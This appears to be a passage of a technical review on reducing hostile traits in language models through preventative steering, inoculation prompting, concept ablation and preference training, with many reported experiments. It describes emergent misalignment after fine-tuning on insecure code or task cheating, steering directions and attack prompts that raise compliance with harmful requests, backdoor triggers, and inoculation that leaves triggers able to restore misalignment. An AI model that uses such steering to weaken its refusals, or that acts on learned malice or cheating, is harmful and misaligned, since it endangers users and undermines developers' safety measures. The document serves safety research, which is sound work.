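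The result also holds in open-weight models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Steering a version of Gemma 3 27B that had not been trained on harmful advice with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62 per cent. Features picked at random from those that had changed most during fine-tuning almost never had such an effect.

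Strengthening features that the harmful training had weakened could also repair a model. After the medical training, turning up a feature for claims about being an assistant lowered misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. However, subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment did not always work well. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the strongest one did not work across all three kinds of training data.

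Developers could also use the toxic persona as an early warning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that it became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while their behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Developers could also undo much of the damage with little further training. After 35 more training steps on secure code, only 0.1 per cent of the answers from a misaligned GPT-4o were still misaligned. With correct health advice, it was 0.5 per cent.

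It is less clear whether text written by people can cause emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues took web documents that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them about villains or domination, and turned them into training conversations. When they kept the human text nearly intact, at most 4.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, and at that setting 32 per cent were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new conversations based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, and less than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. Abusive comments from real people may therefore be less likely to make a model broadly malicious, though they can still teach it to be abusive.

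### Adding the trait during training

If fine-tuning makes a model hostile by strengthening a hostile direction, a developer could supply that direction from outside while the model trains. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, called this preventative steering. It has four steps:

1. Extract the trait direction v from the original model, as for ordinary steering.
2. During fine-tuning, add the direction, scaled by the steering coefficient α, to the residual stream at a chosen layer.
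3. Compute the loss and update the weights as usual, with the direction still in place.
4. After training, stop adding the direction.

The loss for a training answer with tokens s₁ to sₙ is

Loss = −Σᵢ ln p(sᵢ | prompt, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁; with αv added)

The training loss is large when the model gives the training answer a low probability, and larger losses generally lead to larger changes in the weights. Suppose a support conversation contains both a sneer and the correct way to reset a router. The hostility direction that the developer adds during training already makes the sneer more likely, so the sneer's tokens contribute less to the loss and training shifts the weights less toward hostility. The direction provides no information about routers, so the model still has to learn how to reset one. Once the developer removes the direction, the model should be able to explain the reset without sneering.

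Subtracting a direction while the model runs can suppress a trait, but as *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) points out, it doesn't stop fine-tuning from encoding the trait in the weights. Subtraction may also remove something useful. Two of the developers of preventative steering taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6 to 93 per cent but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the hallucination direction afterwards brought hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy fell to 37 per cent. With preventative steering, accuracy was 79 per cent at the same level of hallucination, and MMLU scores hardly changed.

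### Asking for the trait in the training prompts

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through prompts. When the training data contains rude answers, the developer adds an instruction such as "be rude" to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged and removes the instruction after training. The instruction makes rude answers more likely, so the model needs to change less to predict them. The method needs no access to activations, so a developer can use it through an ordinary fine-tuning service.

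Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a simple formula for how much of a trait remains. Let T₀ be the strength of the trait before training, T_p its strength before training with the instruction in the prompt, and T* its strength in the training answers. If training makes the model match those answers, then the trait's strength afterwards, without the instruction, is

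T_after = T₀ + k · (T* − T_p)

The constant k is the fraction of the learned change that remains after the developer removes the instruction. Suppose a model starts with a hostility score of 5, the training answers score 60, and k is 1.

| Instruction during training | Hostility with the instruction, before training | Change from training | Hostility afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +55 | 60 |
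| Weak | 30 | +30 | 35 |
| Strong | 60 | 0 | 5 |

If an instruction made the model more hostile than the data, the formula would give a negative change, and the model would end up less hostile than it was originally. The researchers note that the same formula can describe preventative steering, with the added direction in place of the instruction. The formula is only a rough model. In tests on GPT-4.1 mini with traits such as brevity and empathy, k was close to 1 but somewhat lower for large changes.

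The formula also suggests when inoculation may block a useful trait. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful. The model did not learn to be playful, but it also learned little empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. A developer who inoculates against rudeness might likewise prevent a model from learning to be frank.

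Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, or on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made the model misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

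The instruction's meaning mattered, as did small differences in its wording. A prompt saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors prevented misalignment, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. After training on insecure code, prompts that mentioned malice almost completely prevented misalignment, while those that mentioned only being evil worked less well.

### The experiment on toxic Reddit replies

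Wichers and colleagues also tested inoculation on toxic text. They selected 24,000 pairs of posts and replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and others try to argue them out of it. Every selected reply was both persuasive and toxic. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2-7B to write such replies, but wanted it to learn persuasion without abuse.

A Claude model rated persuasiveness from 0 to 10, and the harassment score from OpenAI's moderation classifier measured toxicity from 0 to 1. The training replies averaged 5.82 for persuasiveness and 0.362 for harassment. The comparison model was trained on the same replies without inoculation and received a safety instruction only during testing.

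Four of the five inoculation prompts gave lower harassment scores than this comparison. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than the milder "Write a harassing response", as the formula predicts. Prompts that drew more harassment from the untrained model generally prevented more of it after training (a correlation of 0.69 across all the prompts tested). Asking for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API" did not work, and neither did irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English". The successful prompts also made the replies slightly more persuasive, though the judge may have found polite arguments more convincing.

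This is the most direct evidence that inoculation can keep a model from learning toxic language, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter base model and one forum. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because the model gradually stops treating the instruction as a request for something unusual. Using the method on Reddit replies that were not toxic also made the model worse at following instructions in general, so inoculating every dataset as a precaution could do harm.

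A prompt may also prevent only the behaviour it describes. In another experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 2B Instruct on maths conversations in which the assistant praised the user and agreed with their answer. Instructing the model to give praise during training reduced its praise afterwards, but it still agreed with wrong answers. Similarly, instructing a model to swear during training could reduce its swearing afterwards without reducing its contempt for the user.

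### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model may have learned to show the trait only in certain situations. Tan and colleagues still got misaligned answers from their inoculated models by using other system prompts, including one that only mentioned how securely the model writes code. According to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), researchers have also brought misalignment back by restoring the original inoculation prompt, paraphrasing it or hinting at the same behaviour.

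*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a small experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment in normal use also triggered it most strongly when a user repeated them. A stronger inoculation prompt might therefore make a chatbot more polite to most users but more abusive to anyone who repeats the prompt. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent during reinforcement learning, so the method can have a large effect even if it leaves a trigger behind.

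The Reddit model did not show this problem. When Wichers and colleagues prompted it for a mean reply, it scored lower for harassment than the model they had trained without inoculation. But the uninoculated model had learned to write toxic replies by default, so the comparison doesn't show whether the inoculated model had become more likely than the original Qwen2-7B to write harassing replies when prompted for them.

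Developers can also inoculate a model earlier, during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), when models were later fine-tuned on risky advice, this lowered the misalignment rate from 0.49 to 0.21 on questions similar to the training data and from 0.41 to 0.17 on other questions. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

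### Blocking the direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted direction during training, whereas preventative steering adds it so that the model doesn't need to become more hostile. At every training step, concept ablation applies the same projection removal as in steering. The model can't improve its predictions by becoming more hostile in that direction, so it has to learn the task some other way. After training, the developer runs the model without removing the direction.

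Betley and colleagues cite results in which suppressing misaligned activations during fine-tuning substantially reduced emergent misalignment, but researchers don't fully understand why the method works. It removes a direction from the activations, which changes the activations and also stops training from adjusting the weights along that direction. The method's developers tested these two effects separately in a Qwen and a Mistral model. In one model, changing the activations alone worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it had no benefit, but blocking the weight adjustments alone recovered most of the effect.

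Concept ablation also requires the developer to know which direction fine-tuning would otherwise strengthen. A hostility direction extracted from insults might differ from the one that training on insecure code strengthens. Preventative steering may depend less on finding the exact direction, because adding any direction that produces similar behaviour could make it less necessary for the model to learn that behaviour.

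### An audit of preventative steering

The developers of preventative steering recommended it because it preserved MMLU scores, but did not test whether it also preserved a model's refusals of harmful requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this for sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

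They fine-tuned each model on data that taught one of the traits and added the trait's direction at a single layer. They repeated this with coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25, where 0 is ordinary fine-tuning. At each setting, they measured trait expression, coherence and MMLU, and ran three safety tests. Two of these, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, measure how often, or how fully, a model complies with harmful requests. For the third, they counted how often the model complied with the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

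Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points over any set of coefficients. But preventative steering only partly kept the models from learning the traits. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised trait expression from 4–34 per cent in the original models to 89–100 per cent. The table shows how much trait expression remained at the highest coefficient, and how the share of successful HarmBench attacks changed between coefficients 0 and 3.

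| Model | Trait | Trait expression at 3 (%) | HarmBench success, from 0 to 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 → 48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

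The best result was for sycophancy in Llama, where expression fell to 27.9 per cent. For hallucination in the same model, it was still 94.6 per cent. The earlier experiment with new facts worked much better, returning invention to its original level. One possible reason is that it added the direction at every layer. Tang and colleagues also chose the layers for Qwen2.5-14B by scaling up those for the 7-billion-parameter model, so a search might have found better ones.

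They also subtracted the directions while running the original models, without fine-tuning them. This pushed trait expression below 6 per cent in every model. Coherence stayed above 89 per cent except for hallucination in Llama, where it fell to 40 per cent at a coefficient of 3. These results can't be fairly compared with those from preventative steering, even though subtraction seems far more effective. Subtraction started from models that showed the traits at most 34 per cent of the time, while preventative steering had to work against training data that taught the traits. A fair test would subtract the direction from the fine-tuned models.

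The hallucination direction improved safety considerably, reducing HarmBench success by 39 to 85 percentage points and also lowering StrongREJECT scores. Most of the improvement came at coefficients up to 1.25, where trait expression was still above 96 per cent, so the direction affected refusals much more than hallucination. The benefit didn't always grow with the coefficient. In Llama, HarmBench success was lowest, at 14.5 per cent, with a coefficient of 2.25, and rose at higher ones. On XSTest, compliance with unsafe prompts levelled off at roughly 25 to 30 per cent in the smaller Qwen model and 37 to 43 per cent in the larger one.

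Much of this improvement may only reverse damage from the training data. Without steering, HarmBench success in Llama was 61 per cent after training on hallucination data but 8 per cent after training on sycophancy data. A model that learns to invent answers may also learn to answer requests it should refuse. If the hallucination direction includes this willingness to answer, adding the direction during training would reduce how much the weights change to produce that willingness. The audit did not report whether the steered models also refused more harmless requests. If they did, the improvement would be less valuable.

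For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the tests gave conflicting results, so a developer who ran only one of them could have reached the wrong conclusion about safety. In Llama, HarmBench success rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. In the smaller Qwen model, StrongREJECT scores fell from 17 to 5 per cent, but XSTest compliance rose slightly. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench success did not change, StrongREJECT scores fell from 67 to 61 per cent, and XSTest compliance rose from 42 to 59 per cent.

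Each result comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. The audit also didn't test any hostile trait, such as rudeness, and it measured compliance with harmful requests rather than toxic language. Its results for sycophancy and hallucination differed so much that neither is a good basis for predicting the effect of a hostile direction.

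## Side effects of steering on safety, ability and other traits

An intervention on a trait is effective if it changes that trait, and specific if it leaves everything else alone. It can be one without the other. In the audit by Tang and colleagues, adding the hallucination direction during training affected refusals much more than hallucination. A developer who subtracts a hostility direction and measures only toxicity would miss a side effect like this.

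### Why overlapping directions cause side effects

Suppose a model has a hostility direction v = (0.8, 0.6) and a refusal direction r = (0, 1), along which its activations move when it declines a harmful request. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Subtracting 2v from an activation lowers its hostility component by 2, as intended, but lowers its refusal component by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. In general, subtracting αv changes the component along r by −α(v·r).

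The obvious remedy is to remove the overlap from the steering direction before using it:

v⊥ = v − (v·r) · r = (0.8, 0)

| Change | Activation | Along hostility | Along refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 3.6 | 2 |
| Subtract 2v | (1.4, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Subtract 2v⊥ | (1.4, 2) | 2.32 | 2 |

This leaves the refusal component unchanged, but the hostility component falls by 1.28 instead of 2. The developer loses about a third of the intended effect unless they steer harder.

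Trait directions in real models can overlap even more than this. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for both ends of each Big Five trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They describe the directions as approximately perpendicular, but those for calm and dependable had a cosine similarity of 0.75, and those for outgoing and careless had one of 0.64.

The effects on behaviour were smaller than one might expect from these numbers. The nervous and careless directions had a cosine similarity of 0.60. Adding the nervous direction with a coefficient of 2 raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2, so the side effect was 18 per cent as large as the intended one. Developers can use cosine similarity to help decide which side effects to test for, but not to determine how large those effects will be.

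### Side effects across 17 datasets

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured efficacy and specificity together in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used five steering methods to make the models comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less social bias, and then tested what else had changed. They call unintended changes entanglement:

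Entanglement = √[ (1/n) · Σ (y′ − y)² ]

Here y and y′ are the scores on one dataset before and after steering, and the sum covers the n datasets that don't measure the target. Because the differences are squared, an accidental improvement counts as much as an accidental harm of the same size. The average can also hide a severe change in one score. If one of 16 scores falls by 40 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is only 10.

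Entanglement was highest for moral and political judgement and for social behaviours such as sycophancy, favouring a brand and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. It exceeded 10 per cent in Llama and reached about 5 per cent in the other two models. The worst-affected social behaviour deteriorated by 76 per cent. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2 per cent.

The test most closely related to toxicity measured whether the models agreed with toxic statements about social groups. Steering towards compliance with harmful requests made Llama do much worse on this test but hardly affected Qwen. Making a model refuse less therefore doesn't always make it more hateful, although agreeing with a hateful statement is different from writing one.

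Side effects could go in opposite directions depending on the model or the steering method. Steering to reduce contradictions of a given text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. When Siu and colleagues used two methods to stop Llama from making unsupported claims, one also reduced contradictions of a given text, while the other increased them.

To compare methods, one study divided each method's effectiveness by its entanglement, a measure of side effects. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio must mean that the target behaviour got worse, although the study describes it as a sign that side effects outweighed the benefit. Affine concept editing, a variant of projection removal, had the best ratios for harmful compliance in all three models, but its ratio for hallucination in Gemma was −0.96. A method's success on one trait is therefore weak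 evidence that it will work on another.

Siu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first rejected any direction that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this check, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. The second was a gate that steered only on relevant prompts. For harmful compliance, the gate kept the full effect of steering with fewer side effects. It did poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold. Steering Llama against hallucination made it more biased and more compliant with harmful requests, even with the gate.

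### How steering changes refusals

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) focused on refusals in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Gemma-7B-it and Qwen2.5-Instruct at 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B. They extracted directions for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and claims of self-awareness, none of which was meant to control refusal. They then counted how many harmful requests drew an unsafe answer, with and without one of two simple attack prompts.

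Without an attack prompt, steering typically changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. With an attack prompt, the changes ranged from a rise of 57 points to a fall of 50. Steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised its share of unsafe answers to plain requests from 4 to 42 per cent, and adding an attack prompt raised it to 80 per cent.

A behaviour's meaning was a poor guide to how steering towards it affected safety. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models less safe, as one might expect from more compliant characters. But steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered the share of unsafe answers. In the Qwen models, the same direction also caused many more refusals of harmless requests, so at least part of the apparent improvement came from a general reluctance to answer.

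Overlap with the refusal direction predicted these effects much better. In five of the six models, the correlation between a direction's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on unsafe answers was between −0.92 and −0.95. Directions that pointed along refusal made the model safer, while those that pointed against it made the model less safe. Qwen 3B showed no such relationship. The correlations in the other five models are strong, but the published statistics imply that each is based on only about nine directions.

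To test whether the overlap was the cause, Li and colleagues removed it from each direction, as in the example above. The average change in unsafe answers shrank by 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B, the change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points under one of the attacks. Judging by the correlations, the reduction should have been much larger, so overlap with one refusal direction seems to be only part of the explanation.

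Li and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gap. Refusal may depend on several directions, so steering can still affect the others after one is removed from the steering direction. Later layers may also rebuild the removed component. In either case, removing the overlap only partly fixes the problem, and a developer still has to test the steered model on both harmful and harmless requests.

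### Harmless-looking traits that weaken safeguards

Feng and colleagues tested whether steering makes a model less safe, using both directions a developer might expect to cause trouble, such as selfishness, and ones they might not, such as creativity. They added each of their ten directions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a coefficient of 1 and gave the model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard safety test. The table shows the results for eight of the ten directions.

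| Direction added | Change in trait score | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.3 |
| Inventive | +25.1 | 29.8 |
| Careless | +81.0 | 29.1 |
| Outgoing | +39.6 | 26.5 |
| Self-interested | +4.9 | 25.9 |
| Compassionate | +5.1 | 24.1 |
| Solitary | +15.8 | 24.0 |
| Nervous | +32.6 | 21.1 |
| Consistent | +18.1 | 20.5 |

Steering toward inventiveness weakened the safeguards most, while steering toward nervousness or a preference for routine ("consistent") strengthened them. The paper gives no margins of error for these percentages, so the differences of about one point could be due to chance.

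Adding the self-interested direction had little effect on safety, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training. But it also barely made the model more self-interested, raising its score only from 7.7 to 12.6 out of 100, so the test doesn't show how safe a selfish model would be. The compassionate direction, which is the most relevant to reducing toxicity, seems harmless here, but the model was already so compassionate that there was little room for change. The safety test also covered only adding directions, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer subtracts a hostile one.

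Feng and colleagues recommend testing each combination of directions before deployment, leaving out or limiting the risky traits, and filtering the output as well.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Steering can also make a model less capable, and many experiments check for this with multiple-choice exams such as MMLU. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues warn that these exams can miss damage to written answers. They tried to switch off backdoors with steering in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when a prompt contains a particular trigger. No single steering intervention worked across a whole model family without breaking some of the models.

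Steering can harm written answers much more than it harms multiple-choice exam scores. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model only has to compare the probabilities of four letters, and if steering lowers all four in the same proportion, the model still picks the same letter. A written answer requires hundreds of decisions, each of which depends on the text so far. Suppose steering adds a 0.5 per cent chance at every token that the text goes off course and doesn't recover. The score on an exam with one-token answers would fall by at most about half a percentage point, but the chance that a 200-token answer stays on course would be 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

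This fits the earlier result from *Steering at the Source*, where answers could become incoherent while MMLU scores hardly changed. It also casts some doubt on the SteeringSafety finding that reasoning stayed stable, because both of its reasoning tests were multiple-choice. A better test would apply the same steering as in normal use, have the model write explanations, summaries or code, and score that text.

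### Combining several style directions

Zeng and colleagues found that many pairs of traits interfered with each other when steered at the same time. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) later combined up to four directions at once, from a set of 36 for writing styles such as a formal tone, rhyme or sarcasm.

The table shows results for several ways of combining two directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives the average change in trait score compared with steering one trait alone, followed by the coherence of the text. Trait scores and coherence are both on scales from 0 to 100.

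| Way of combining | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then added | −28.5 / 36.8 | −15.7 / 56.0 |
| Each at a different layer | −26.6 / 40.5 | −18.9 / 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned directions | −29.9 / 47.9 | −19.9 / 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 / 97.0 | −25.7 / 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 / 75.9 | −22.7 / 87.6 |

Every method weakened the traits by at least 15 points. Only the two methods that first scaled the directions to equal length kept average coherence above 75 in both models. Removing the overlap between directions produced the least coherent text in Qwen, so overlap can't be the only problem. The total size of the change probably matters as well.

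With four traits, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested styles. The equal-length methods became more coherent as traits were added, but perhaps only because they were steering less. The average of four perpendicular directions of length 1 has a length of 0.5, and each trait gets a quarter of the push it would get alone. Subbiah and colleagues suggest increasing the coefficient with the number of traits, which requires retuning it for every combination. For toxicity, it may be simpler to extract one direction from the kind of abusive text the developer wants to prevent.

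### Effects that vary between prompts

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that the effect of even a single direction varied widely and often didn't carry over to prompts unlike those used for extraction. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* criticised researchers for testing each method in its own setting, with no common benchmark to show how well it generalised.

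Subbiah and colleagues also found that many styles became much weaker when they moved from short questions to writing emails and summaries. The weakening was greatest in summaries, though the tweet style became stronger. They used a different judge and rating scale for the emails and summaries, which may explain some of the change.

A fall in average toxicity can hide increases on some prompts. If subtracting hostility lowers toxicity by 10 points on 80 per cent of prompts and raises it by 20 points on the rest, the average still falls by 4 points. Reporting the share of prompts on which toxicity rises would reveal these increases. Developers can reduce that share by extracting and tuning the direction on prompts like those their users write.

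### When a model returns to the question

Some models partly undo steering while they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain topics while steering them towards an unrelated subject. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they turned up a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

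Llama-3.3-70B restarted like this in 7.4 per cent of about 4,900 steered answers, and in 3.8 per cent the last attempt was better than the first. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters recovered in less than 1 per cent. The judge found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. The count includes only restarts the model put into words, so unstated recoveries may be more common.

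Self-correction seems to depend mainly on the text the model has already written. When given the beginning of an off-topic answer, the unsteered model corrected itself more often than the steered model did. But on-topic text didn't fully explain why the steered model stayed on topic after a correction. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction reduced the share of successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, so these features explain only part of the behaviour.

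McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model's resistance to steering could protect it from malicious steering but also interfere with steering meant to make it safer. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track after going off topic raised its rate of successful recovery to 14.8 per cent, so a developer should test the steering together with the system prompt. Resistance may matter less when the aim is to reduce toxicity, because a polite answer to the user's question contains no obvious mistake for the model to correct.

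### Whether steering will weaken in larger models

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that models will become more resistant to steering as they improve. Steering fails if it is too weak, because the model recovers from it, or too strong, because the text becomes incoherent. If better models can recover from stronger steering, the range of useful strengths could shrink until none is left.

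The post supports this with a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models. The author tried to make them say that a caracara, a type of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at some steering strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent first. The author admits that the method was very simple and that a specific false fact may be unusually hard to induce. Making a model more polite, by contrast, doesn't require it to contradict a fact it has learned.

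*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found a similar decline and summarised it with a formula for the largest effect y in a model with x parameters, apparently in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

This gives about 0.21 for 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. Meta released Llama 2 in only these three sizes, and a curve with three adjustable constants can pass through three points even if the pattern does not hold for other models.

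Training may matter as much as size. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, a Llama model gave a tempting wrong answer between 31 and 69 per cent of the time, depending on how strongly it was steered. The same kind of steering changed this rate by at most 5 points in a model trained to imitate another model's written reasoning, though stronger steering might have changed it more. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains why only their largest model resisted steering. They steered it about 41 per cent of the way through its layers, compared with 48 to 62 per cent in the others, so it had more layers left in which to recover.

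Other results suggest that steering does not weaken in larger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues suppressed concepts successfully in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters by training the steering direction. In the Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested, the average effect of steering on unsafe answers under one attack grew from 3.3 points at 3 billion parameters to 17.9 at 32 billion. The side effects of steering may therefore persist in larger models even if its intended effects weaken.

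### Rare severe outputs

A low average toxicity score doesn't rule out occasional extreme abuse. Suppose two steered models each write 10,000 answers. All of model A's answers score 0.05 for toxicity. Model B's score 0.03, except for ten that score 0.95. Model B has the lower average, 0.031 against 0.05, but only it produces severe abuse. A tester who read 500 of its answers chosen at random would miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time.

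Steering can easily produce results like model B's if it works on most answers but fails completely on a few. One remedy is to report the average for the worst answers as well as the average for all answers. For the worst 0.1 per cent, the average is 0.05 for model A and 0.95 for model B.

If a test finds no severe answers at all, the true rate could still be above zero. When n independent answers include no severe one, the highest rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level satisfies

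(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Generating 25 continuations for each of the 1,199 prompts in the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts gives about 30,000 texts. Even if none were severely toxic, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or 100 severely toxic answers a day for a service that writes a million a day. The rate in actual use could be even higher, because continuations of the same prompt aren't independent and users' prompts differ from those in the test.

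Testers can also estimate how often rarer outputs occur by fitting a curve to the highest observed scores and extending it. This requires far fewer samples, but it assumes that the worst outputs follow the same pattern as less severe ones. The assumption fails if severe abuse has a separate cause, such as a phrase that brings back a hostile character the model learned in fine-tuning. Ordinary prompts might never contain that phrase, so testers also need to search deliberately for prompts that make the steered model abusive.

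## Comparison with preference training and data filtering

Preference training and data filtering are more established ways of reducing toxic output than prompts, steering and weight edits. Preference training fine-tunes a language model to favour civil answers over abusive ones, while data filtering removes abusive text from the training data. Neither method requires the developer to identify a trait, but both can change a model's behaviour on many different prompts.

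### From demonstrations to preferences

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict good answers written by people or other models. Gehman and colleagues did something similar when they continued training GPT-2 on about 150,000 non-toxic web documents. Because the examples contain only text the model should write, this kind of training makes insults less likely only indirectly, by making other text more likely.

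Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, adds comparisons between answers. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the developer uses people's choices between two answers to the same prompt x to train a reward model R, which predicts such choices:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

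If one answer's reward is 2 higher than the other's, for example, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its own answers get a high average value of

R(y) − β · ln[ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

Here p is the answer's probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term penalises answers that have become much more likely than they were, which keeps the model close to the copy. The constant β sets the size of the penalty.

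### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for the model that maximises the expression above, the reward of an answer equals β · ln[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore use the logarithm in place of the reward and train directly on pairs of a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋:

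Loss = −ln σ( β · ln[ p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x) ] − β · ln[ p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x) ] )

In plain terms, the loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured from where each started.

Before training, p equals p₀ for both answers, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a civil answer and cuts the probability of an abusive one to a quarter of its original value. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.12. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.59, so further changes can lower it much more. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the original.

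DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. In the example with β = 1, the weight on the pair falls from 1/2 at the start to 1/9. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. GPT-2 Large degenerated similarly when Ilharco and colleagues trained it to make toxic comments less likely. But DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can decrease even when both answers become less likely, as long as the abusive answer's probability falls further.

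### How DPO makes GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium to find out whether DPO removes the parts of a model that produce abuse or only stops them from becoming active. They trained a probe on 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, then looked for neurons that write to the residual stream in the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted swearwords or insults such as "idiots" and "losers".

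They then trained the model with DPO on preference pairs created without human judgments. For each pair, GPT-2 continued a Wikipedia sentence normally to produce the preferred text, and a guided decoding method made it write a toxic continuation as the rejected text. They made 24,576 pairs, but training stopped improving the model after about 6,000.

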